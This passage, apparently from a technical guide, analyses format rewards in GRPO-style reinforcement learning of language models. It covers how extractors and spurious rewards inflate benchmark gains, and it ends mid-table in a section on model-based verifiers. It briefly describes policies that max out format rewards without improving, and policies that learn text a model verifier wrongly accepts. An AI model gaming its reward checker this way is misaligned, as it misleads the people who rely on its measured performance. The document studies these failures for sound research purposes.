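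A third option is to penalize incorrect formatting. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, tested a reward of −1 for any output in the wrong format, even if its answer was correct. Finally, the format term can be implicit, with no separate reward for format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open project in the style of R1-Zero, extracts only the text between a pair of answer tags and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer outside the tags gets 0.

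The table compares these rewards with the score on a benchmark that requires the format. The added version uses a checker that can read answers in any format.

| Output | Benchmark score | Multiplied or implicit | Added, w = 0.1 | −1 for wrong form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, required form | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Right, other form | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, required form | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
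| Wrong, other form | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The multiplied and implicit rewards equal the benchmark score for every kind of output, so raising the average reward raises the score. The added reward differs from the score in the second and third rows. A stricter checker would fix the second row, but wrong answers in the required form, shown in the third row, would still receive a reward of 0.1. The average reward would then be the benchmark score plus 0.1 times the share of outputs in the required form.

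Adding a format term can make the reward rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy always uses a box and scores 30%, while another uses a box 60% of the time and scores 33%. With a format weight of w = 0.1, the first gets an average reward of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and the second 0.33 + 0.06 = 0.39, so the reward favors the policy with the lower score. With w = 1, the gap widens to 1.30 against 0.93. This conflict arises only when using the box lowers accuracy, since a policy that always answers correctly in a box is best under either measure.

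The −1 penalty can be equivalent to DeepSeek's bonus. Adding 1 to every reward in the last column gives 2, 0, 1 and 0, which are the rewards from an added term with w = 1 and a checker that reads only the required form. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, so the penalty and the bonus produce the same advantages.

If the benchmark accepts answers in any form, the multiplied and implicit versions are too strict, and the plain reward c matches the score. An implicit term can also differ from the benchmark in how it extracts the answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published guide to this kind of training, recommends an extractor that returns nothing unless the output contains exactly one box. Many benchmark checkers take the last box instead. An output that boxes an intermediate result and then the right answer would get no reward in training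 but would be marked correct on those benchmarks.

A softer version of multiplication, c + w·c·f, gives credit for a correct answer in any format and adds a bonus if it uses the required one. Wrong answers get nothing, even in the required format. This doesn't match a strict benchmark's scoring exactly, but a model that rarely uses the required format can still get some reward for correct answers.

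### A small weight under GRPO

A weight of 0.1 looks like a safe compromise, since a right answer then earns ten times as much as the right form. But GRPO's normalization can cancel the weight. Suppose all eight outputs to a hard question are wrong, and four of them use the required form. These four get 0.1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is also 0.05. The advantages are

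(0.1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = +1 and (0 − 0.05) / 0.05 = −1.

For any weight w, even 0.001, the mean and the standard deviation are both w/2, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the format as strongly as it would towards right answers in a group with four right and four wrong.

Without a format term, this group would have no effect on the policy. Such groups can be very common. Verma describes a run in which a 32-billion-parameter model attempted hard competition problems eight times each, with a right-or-wrong reward. In about 70% of the training steps, every answer was wrong and the policy received no signal. A format term would have turned many of those steps into full-sized updates that reinforced only the format.

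Verma also describes a common complaint on community forums, in which the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. He gives no measurements, but the arithmetic shows how this can happen. Once all eight outputs use the required format, their rewards are equal again, so the reward no longer drives the model to change. By then, the average reward has risen, but the model is no better at solving the problems.

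In a group with some right answers, the same weight has much less effect. Suppose two outputs are right and well formed, three are wrong and well formed, and three are wrong and malformed. Their rewards are 1.1, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.3125 and a standard deviation of about 0.457. The advantages are about +1.72 for the right outputs, −0.47 for the well-formed wrong ones and −0.68 for the malformed ones. With a reward for correctness alone, they would be about +1.73 for the right outputs and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The format term therefore barely changes the advantage of the right outputs, and training still discourages all the wrong ones, the malformed ones a little more.

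With DeepSeek's equal weights, the advantages in the same group are +1.44, +0.16 and −1.12. The wrong but well-formed outputs now have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely. This happens whenever the format weight exceeds the share of right outputs divided by the share of malformed ones, which is 0.25 / 0.375 ≈ 0.67 in this group. With only one right output instead of two, the threshold would be half as high.

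The language-consistency reward can keep changing the policy even when every answer is right. If eight right outputs all have the required tags, but four use the target language for 98% of their words and four for 100%, the rewards differ by only 0.02, yet the advantages are again +1 and −1. This may have contributed to the slight drop in coding, because the policy keeps receiving large updates unrelated to solving the problem.

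### Changing the normalization

Dividing by the standard deviation causes this problem, and GRPO works without that division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. The paper removes the division because of the bias towards very easy and very hard questions described earlier. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each output's contribution by its length.

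In the group where every answer is wrong, Dr. GRPO gives well-formed outputs an advantage of +0.05 and malformed ones −0.05, so the format weight of 0.1 again affects the size of the advantages. In the mixed group, the advantages are +0.79 for correct outputs, −0.21 for well-formed wrong ones and −0.31 for malformed ones.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes each reward separately within the group, then applies the weights and adds the results. In the failed group, correctness never varies, so it contributes nothing, while format gives +1 and −1, which become +0.1 and −0.1 after weighting. In the mixed group, correctness gives +1.73 and −0.58, and format gives +0.77 to the five well-formed outputs and −1.29 to the three malformed ones. A malformed wrong output therefore gets −0.58 − 0.1 × 1.29 ≈ −0.71.

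The table puts the methods side by side.

| Method | Weight | All wrong: well formed / malformed | Mixed: right | Mixed: wrong, well formed | Mixed: wrong, malformed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0 | no signal | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GRPO | 0.1 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.72 | −0.47 | −0.68 |
| GRPO | 1 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.1 | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.79 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
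| GDPO | 0.1 | +0.10 / −0.10 | +1.81 | −0.50 | −0.71 |

When the format term has a weight of 0.1, GRPO gives a wrong answer in the correct format in the first group an advantage 58% as large as that of a right answer in the mixed group. Under Dr. GRPO and GDPO, the figure is about 6%.

GDPO also divides all advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch of questions, a step the table leaves out. This normally rescales every group alike and doesn't affect the balance between format and correctness. But if every answer in the batch is wrong, as in most steps of Verma's run, only the format part varies. If half the outputs to each question are well formed, all the advantages are +0.1 or −0.1, their standard deviation is 0.1, and the division restores them to +1 and −1. A small format weight therefore reduces the format term's influence in GDPO only if some questions in the batch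 have both right and wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO mainly on the grounds that adding rewards before normalizing them loses information. Suppose there are two outputs and two equally weighted rewards, and one output earns no reward. GRPO gives the other output the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for both. They also claim that GDPO can learn from groups in which all totals are equal. But their formula also gives every output zero advantage when, for example, two outputs are right but lack the required format and one is wrong but has it. Each output earns exactly one of the two rewards, so its two normalized values are equal and opposite and sum to zero. With equal weights, neither method favors correctness over format. The softer multiplied reward does, because it gives 1 to the two right outputs and 0 to the wrong one.

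These differences in normalization probably matter little when correctness is the only reward. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the methods on GSM8K by training a 1-billion-parameter model in short runs of 80 steps. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. Its average gain of about 1 point was smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs.

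The choice can matter much more with a format term. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
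| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model failed to learn the format in all five runs. The format reward's range was only a sixth of the correctness reward's, so a weak effect was predictable, but complete failure is more surprising. Accuracy was less than a point below that of standard GRPO. The benchmark's accuracy score evidently didn't require the format, so the format term rewarded something that hardly affected the score.

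Liu and colleagues also found that lowering a reward's weight often fails when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In their example, a reward for short solutions worked better when it was given only for right answers than when its weight was halved. Verma titles a chapter on GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed", so the method may be less reliable than their results suggest.

### Removing the term

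Several teams have each trained a model both with and without a format term beside the correctness reward. In *Video-ToC*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same size on medical questions. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a visual reasoning model, and *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) tests models on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trains a model to judge other models' outputs. The table shows agreement with the reference judgments for this last paper and accuracy for the others.

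| Study | Benchmark | With format term | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues | MMVU | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| | MVBench | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| | VideoMME | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Taveekitworachai and colleagues | medical multiple choice | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| *ATLAS* | BLINK | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* | MGSM, 7B model | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| | MGSM, 3B model | 64.7 | 61.6 |
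| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | RewardBench | 79.7 | 77.9 |
| | JudgeBench | 49.7 | 42.9 |
| | RMB | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| | RM-Bench | 59.3 | 60.9 |

Tan and colleagues' result follows almost necessarily from their setup. Their model had already learned the required tags from 1,000 example solutions before reinforcement learning, and the prompt described the tags in detail. After training, 100% of its outputs had the right format, with or without the format term. A format reward that every output earns cancels out of the advantages, so the differences of up to 0.3 points are probably noise. They also point out that their correctness reward already enforced the format implicitly.

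The medical result has a different explanation. The format term rewarded exactly one pair of tags around the reasoning, with the opening tag at the very start of the output. The multiple-choice score depended on the final choice, so a model could omit the tags without lowering its score. The team had wondered whether the format term explained why its model got 46.3% of open-ended questions right, according to a language-model grader, while AlphaMed, an earlier model trained on the same questions, got only 9.5%. AlphaMed had also trained for about twice as many steps. But neither removing the format term nor training for longer changed the new model much, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

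In *ATLAS*, the model lost 1.3 points without the format term because, as expected, it less reliably produced final answers that the checker could parse. The loss is small enough that a second run might not show it.

Adding the format term raised the judge model's score by nearly 7 points on JudgeBench and lowered it by nearly 3 on RMB. These changes are surprisingly large, because the model, like Tan and colleagues' model, had already learned the format from examples. The paper's explanation is that the format includes a reasoning structure, and that without the term the model tended to skip the reasoning and go straight to a verdict. The term also lowered the paper's measure of bias from 13.6% to 10.8%. A format term may therefore matter more when it keeps the model reasoning than when it rewards tags around reasoning the model would write anyway.

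The MGSM losses of 4.2 and 3.1 points are harder to dismiss because they occurred in both models. Both were instruction-following models, which one would expect to learn a format quickly. Without the format term, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.7%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO, and the larger model scored 73.0%, slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO.

### How often the model already uses the form

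A format term has an effect only in groups where some outputs use the form and others don't. If a share q of outputs use it, and the outputs are independent, a group of eight contains both kinds with probability

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸.

With an implicit term, the form earns reward only when the answer is also right. The last column of this table assumes that 25% of answers are right in either form.

| Outputs in the required form | Groups with both forms | Groups with a right answer in the required form |
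| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 5% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 66% |
| 95% | 34% | 89% |
| 99% | 8% | 90% |

When at least 95% of responses already use the required form, an added format term can improve compliance only a little, and the implicit version rewards right answers in nearly as many groups as it would at full compliance. When only 5% use it, an added term can reinforce the form in about three times as many groups as the implicit version can. This advantage grows on harder questions. If only 1% of answers are right, fewer than one group in 200 contains a right answer in the required form, while a third of the groups still contain responses both with and without that form.

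*Open-Reasoner-Zero* did not need a format term. With a carefully designed prompt, its base model usually produced the required tags, and it quickly learned to do so more reliably from the correctness reward alone. The team found more complicated rewards unnecessary and worried that the model might exploit them.

*Agent World Model* (2026) trains agents that complete tasks by calling tools over as many as 20 turns, and it rewards each step for following the tool's required format. Format errors soon became rare with this reward, whereas without it more than 20% of the format checks still failed after 50 training steps, and the share of tasks completed levelled off below 40%. The reward also shortened the average attempt by about 27%. Format affects much more here than how a checker reads the final answer, because a malformed tool call does nothing, so the agent wastes a turn and has less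 information for the next one.

Format also matters for agents that search for documents while answering a question. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that the program can extract the retrieved information only if the output follows the required format. In the same study, adding a reward for the quality of the retrieved documents brought no significant improvement, and giving that reward more weight made the results worse.

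*SimpleRL-Zoo* found that its −1 format penalty hurt weak base models, although they might seem to have the most to gain from it because they rarely use the format at first. Llama-3.1-8B struggled with the format and wrote increasingly long outputs without getting better at the problems. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start but still did worse later in training.

The way the penalty treats right answers probably explains the Llama result. Suppose a weak model produces two right answers in the wrong form, one wrong answer in the required form, and five wrong answers in the wrong form. Each version of the reward below uses the same checker, except that the implicit version's checker can't read answers in the wrong form.

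| Reward | Right, malformed | Wrong, well formed | Wrong, malformed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 for wrong form | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Added, w = 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.38 | −0.61 |
| Implicit | no signal | no signal | no signal |

Under the penalty, training makes the two right answers less likely and strongly reinforces the wrong one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* describes this as penalizing correct exploration. With an added term and a checker that reads any form, the right answers get by far the largest advantage. An added term therefore seems better for a model that can solve some problems but rarely uses the required form, provided the checker can read its answers. This effect doesn't explain why Qwen got worse later, when most of its outputs should have had the required form.

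An added term can also be temporary. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained on format alone performed about as well as one trained on correctness for about 15 steps, then stopped improving. If models learn the form this quickly, a team could start with an added term and switch to the benchmark's strict rule once nearly all outputs comply. The team could also teach the form with a small set of worked examples before reinforcement learning, as Tan and colleagues did with 1,000, and use the strict rule from the first step.

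## How much of a measured gain is answer format

If a format reward can match a correctness reward for roughly the first 15 steps, some of the improvement that teams credit to better reasoning may come from the model learning where to write its answer. Some researchers have tried to measure this by training with a reward that ignores correctness and seeing how much of the usual gain remains. Others score the same outputs from existing models with two different answer extractors.

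### Training without regard to correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward between runs. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| Outputs that earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Those with the right answer | +29.1 |
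| Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Those that match a common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Half of all outputs, at random | +21.4 |
| Those with any non-empty box | +13.8 |

The format reward recovered a little under half of the gain from the true reward. The random reward did better, although it carries no information. This may be because the format reward stops producing advantages once every output has a box, whereas random rewards keep producing them until the end of the run.

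Shao and colleagues link the gains to this model's frequent use of Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its outputs contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on the spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a 90% share would give 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 ≈ 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even a model that always wrote code would reach only 60.9%. The random reward raised accuracy to about 71%, so the switch to code explains perhaps half of that gain at most, unless the model switched on unusually easy problems.

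The spurious rewards mostly failed on other model families. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with the true reward, and Llama models stayed flat or got worse with the random reward. The gains also depended on the age of the benchmark. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.3 points from the format reward, 10.2 from the random reward and 15.3 from the true reward. On AIME 2025, which was released after the model's training data cutoff, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards produced changes of −0.4 to +4.5 points.

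### Why random rewards might work

Researchers disagree about why the updates from a random reward don't cancel out over many groups, even though they should, because the reward is as likely to favor one output as another.

One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the benchmark's questions. Gupta and Joshi report the main evidence, which comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of them, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), only correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model can have memorized.

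*Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the base model scored lower when a question was wrapped in a chat template than when it was given as plain text. Training on problems like those in MATH-500 mostly raised the score with the template to the level the model had already reached without it. This gain reflects the format of the prompt rather than the format of the answer.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the large gains on MATH-500 to memorized answers, and a small gain on the newer LiveMathBench to format or to abilities the model already had. On LiveMathBench, the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the problem isn't limited to one older model. Llama and OLMo showed no sign of memorization.

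The other main explanation for gains from random rewards is clipping. GRPO often takes several update steps on one batch of outputs, and clipping cancels further pushes on a token once its probability has moved too far, say by 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because a 20% rise would take it to 108%. Clipping can therefore limit random increases for unlikely tokens but not for very likely ones, so the policy drifts towards what it already tended to write. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that these gains are a predictable result of this narrowing.

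*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) sets out both explanations and examines whether clipping provides any useful signal. Gupta and Joshi also describe a third position, that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and strong models of any family can gain from random rewards. They consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination best explains why the gains were smaller on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but clipping could still be what leads models to produce memorized answers.

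### How far a format reward goes

The share of the correctness reward's gain that a format reward can recover varies widely between models. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* rewarded outputs whose answer parsed as well-formed mathematics, whether or not it was correct. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The last column divides the format reward's gain by the correctness reward's gain.

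| Model | Before | Correctness reward | Format reward | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| Llama3.1-8B, further trained on mathematics | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

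DeepSeek-Math-7B started at 1.0% on MATH-500, presumably because the extractor could rarely find its answer, and the format reward alone raised its score to 27.4%. On the same benchmark, the format reward raised Mathstral's score only from 51.4% to 52.0%, while the correctness reward raised it to 61.8%.

The share also depends on the setup. On MATH-500 alone, the format reward recovered 92% of Qwen-Math-7B's gain from the correctness reward in this study, but only 47% in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, who used the same model and collection of training problems. The two teams defined the format differently. The correctness reward also gained less in this study (23.8 points against 29.1), so the same gain from the format reward would be a larger share.

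Clipping can't explain these gains, because the study updated the model only once per batch, which leaves clipping with almost no effect. A run without clipping, which also rewarded moderate length, still averaged 55.0, compared with 56.8 before.

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) ran both controls with Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems that the model can't have memorized. A program generates the problems, and each answer is the count, sum or median of a range of integers that has been filtered and transformed. The study mainly compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many outputs, keeps those that the verifier accepts, and trains the model to imitate them. The scorer was lenient. It took the answer from an answer line if there was one, otherwise from a box, and failing that, it used the last integer anywhere in the output.

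| Training | Greedy accuracy | Average accuracy of 8 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 65.9 to 69.6 | 51.2 to 54.4 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 74.3 to 78.8 | 70.1 to 77.1 |
| GRPO, format reward | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7 | – |

The format reward raised accuracy on sampled outputs by 17.8 points, more than rejection-sampling fine-tuning did, but it didn't raise accuracy under greedy decoding. Part of this difference arose because the share of sampled outputs with an answer line rose from 77% to 99%. Accuracy on sampled outputs started at 42.5%. If every output without an answer line was wrong at that point, the rest were right 42.5 / 0.77 ≈ 55% of the time, so more answer lines alone could raise accuracy to about 55% at most. The remaining five points or more probably came from less erratic sampling, which wouldn't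 help greedy decoding because it already picks the most likely token.

Each control was a single run. The format reward's loss of 3.6 points under greedy decoding is 11 questions out of 300, and evaluating the same model on another machine changed scores by up to 2.3 points, so the format reward may have done no harm. The random reward's loss of nearly 20 points is much harder to attribute to such variation. That loss is consistent with both main explanations of the earlier gains, since these problems were new and the training updated the model only once per batch.

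### Scoring the same outputs twice

The shift in sampled accuracy suggests that format rewards can change more than the format. To isolate the extractor's contribution to measured gains, Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared released models with their base models, without training any new ones. Most of the trained models came from the *SimpleRL-Zoo* team, which had produced them using mathematics problems. Lyu asked whether the models' gains on other subjects were real.

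Each pair of models answered up to 500 questions per benchmark. An extractor copied from public code then scored both models, and the difference between their accuracies is the reported gain. Lyu scored the same outputs again with one fixed extractor, which accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or in a few other places that clearly state an answer. If it finds none, the question counts as wrong for either model. The calculation is

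format gain = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor,

and the format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain.

On a question about a runner's average speed from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B ended its output with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before training and with B in a box after training. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes credits only the second. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, that extractor measured a gain of 30.6 points, while an extractor fixed to accept both formats measured 9.8. Answer format therefore accounted for 20.8 points, or 68%, of the gain measured by the box-only extractor.

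Other extractors gave still other results on the same outputs.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH evaluation code | the last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | a box or a clearly stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code | a box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | a line that begins with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points probably overstates the real gain. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs and 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the right letter, often because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. On this benchmark, training may have improved little except where the model puts its answer.

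Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons on ARC-Challenge and two broader multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Each comparison is one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain totaled 849.2 of the 1,032.8 points reported across all comparisons, or 82%. Using totals avoids the enormous shares that can result from dividing by a single comparison's tiny reported gain.

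The cause was that training changed where the models wrote their answers. Among outputs with a readable answer, 29.5% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 66.9% of the trained models'. Asking for a box in the prompt narrowed this difference, but it lowered the share of the gain due to format only from 86% to 79%.

The 46 comparisons were selected for a clearly positive reported gain from 100 in which the fixed extractor could read both models' answers well enough. This selection makes sense for splitting a gain, but it also favors cases in which the format changed to the trained model's advantage. Over all 100, the average gain was only 7.5 points as reported and 1.6 points with the fixed extractor. The format share hardly changed, at 79%, and the least favorable way of pooling gave 75%.

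### How far the 82% can be trusted

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models labeled which option each of 2,720 outputs chose, and a third model decided the cases where they differed. The first two had neither the answer key nor the name of the model that wrote each output. Where the fixed extractor had found an answer, the check gave the same one 98.6% of the time. The check also found answers that the extractor had missed. These were correct more often for the trained models, so counting them lowered the format share to 77%.

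Lyu decided in advance how close the two figures had to be to count as agreement, and the check was inconclusive by that rule. The interval around the readers' figure runs from 70% to 85%, which still supports the claim that format accounts for most of the reported gain, although no person has checked the readings.

The narrow range of models is a bigger limitation. The 82% comes from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and the three Qwen pairs account for 98.5% of the summed reported gain. Lyu also chose which extractors to apply to which benchmarks. Extractors that look for a boxed answer first account for nearly all of the result, although the repositories they come from mostly don't use them on these benchmarks. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text, gave a format share of 56% on the comparisons that used it.

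For a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with DAPO (a variant of GRPO), the format share was only 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked, and the trained model boxed only 14.8% when not asked, so the two differed much less in where they wrote their answers. One pair isn't enough to tell whether size, the training method or the base model caused the lower share.

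Lyu's figure doesn't apply directly to published gains either, because teams measured those with other prompts and decoding settings. But the published figures for one pair of base and trained models are suggestive. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reported that training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. On Lyu's outputs, the fixed extractor gave 53.6% and 57.4%, and a box-only extractor gave 24.0% and 55.8%. The trained model's three scores are within two points of each other, but the base model's span almost 30, so most of the uncertainty about the gain comes from the base model's score. Lyu cites an essay by Chandak and colleagues that found a similar problem in most of the seven reinforcement-learning papers it covered, which reported base-model scores below the official ones.

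### A second case of double scoring

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) gives an independent example. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with added noise so that the model would reveal little about any one training problem. They scored the same outputs strictly and leniently. On MATH, the strict scorer required a boxed answer, and the lenient one also accepted a completed answer in the text. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday knowledge.

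| Benchmark | Scorer | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | strict | 49.06 | 51.57 | +2.51 |
| MATH | lenient | 50.37 | 51.62 | +1.26 |
| CommonsenseQA | strict | 46.19 | 70.84 | +24.65 |
| CommonsenseQA | lenient | 66.75 | 71.46 | +4.71 |

Answer format accounts for about half of the gain on MATH and 81% of the gain on CommonsenseQA, by Lyu's measure. The strict CommonsenseQA scorer could parse only 64% of the base model's outputs, partly because it treated a discussion of several options as conflicting answers. A second model, trained to imitate outputs that the verifier had accepted, gained 6.22 points on CommonsenseQA under the strict scorer but lost 0.04 under the lenient one, so all of its gain came from format.

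The base model left 668 of the 4,499 MATH problems without a boxed answer. Under lenient scoring, those problems added 1.49 points to the trained model's gain in overall accuracy, and the other 3,831 subtracted 0.24. Some of the remaining gain may therefore reflect the trained model finishing more solutions rather than finding better ones.

These figures come from one small model, and Zhao and colleagues chose the lenient rule for CommonsenseQA after seeing some of the strict scores. On GSM8K, where the scorer accepts any final number, the model still gained 3.60 points, so training did more than teach it to put its answers in boxes.

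### When the format is worth learning

One can object that learning the required format is a real improvement. If a program passes only the contents of the box to another program, an answer outside the box is useless. A model that learns to use the box a benchmark requires has also become better at that benchmark, so a reward that teaches this works as intended.

This is right about the score, but papers usually take a gain on MMLU after training on mathematics as evidence that reasoning carries over to new subjects. Boxing the answer tells a person nothing more than "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" already does. The 32B base model also used the box almost every time it was asked to, so for some models a sentence in the prompt corrects the format as well as a training run does.

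A learned format can also lower a measured score. The simple-evals extractor scored the trained model at exactly 0% in 14 of the 25 comparisons where it could be fairly tested, because the model put its answers in boxes instead of on an "Answer:" line. In a small test by Lyu with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved answers to places that the fixed extractor doesn't cover, and measured accuracy fell by 19 points. Among answers the extractor could still read, accuracy was 75.5% after training, about the same as the 73.8% before.

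The objection is strongest when the base model gives no answer at all, since any reader would count that as a fault. In an early trial with a different prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer to 45% of MMLU questions before training and 24% after. Format accounted for only 31% of the measured gain, because the fixed extractor counts newly stated answers as a gain in answers rather than in format. Training made the model more likely to answer, which is useful, but its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%.

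### Reporting a gain

The easiest safeguard is to name the extractor and store the outputs, so that anyone can score them again on an ordinary computer without repeating the training. Lyu also recommends reporting how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's outputs, which a team can measure before training. If that rate is low, a later gain may come largely from format.

A lenient second extractor can favor either model. In one of Lyu's tests, an extractor with loose patterns found an answer in 80.4% of the base model's outputs and 99.8% of the trained model's. The estimated share of the gain due to format was 55% with this extractor and 88% with the fixed extractor, which found answers at similar rates for the two models. A team should therefore report both extraction rates beside both scores. For multiple choice, it can also avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities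 that the model assigns to the options, although this tests the model without its written reasoning.

Scoring twice can't detect a gain that any training would have produced, such as the recall of memorized answers. The reporting protocol in *Checking the Checkers* therefore includes runs with a random reward and runs with a format-only reward. If the random reward does nearly as well as the true one, the benchmark provides little information about that model. If the format-only reward does nearly as well, rewarding correctness has added little under that scorer. These control runs have to continue well past the first 15 steps or so, because until then even a useful correctness reward may look no better than a format-only one.

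Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing more than one model family, using benchmarks newer than the model, and checking for contamination. They ask authors to name the training verifier and the evaluation grader separately, with versions and extraction settings, and to report results from several seeds. The advice about model families would affect the most papers, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

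## Language models as verifiers

Every extractor described so far passes its result to rules that decide whether the answer matches the key. Some answers can be written in too many ways for rules to cover, so many teams use a second language model to make the comparison. This model-based verifier accepts correct answers that rules reject, but it also accepts some text that no person would mistake for an answer, and a policy can learn to write that text.

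### Where rules give out

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of correct answers that rules reject. One problem asks for an angle, the key is π/4, and the model answers 45°. The two are equal, but a program can match them only if it takes into account that the question is about angles. "3 hours" and "180 minutes" pose the same kind of problem. In a question about the diagonals of a polygon with n sides, the key uses the symbol for "n choose 4", and the model writes out n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A programmer could add a rule for each of these cases, but the next dataset would need more rules.

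To measure how often this happens, the team took problems from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o label 8,000 model outputs as right or wrong. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels and nearly always agreed with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team then ran three rule-based verifiers on the outputs of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives the percentage of right answers that each verifier accepted.

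| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 86 |
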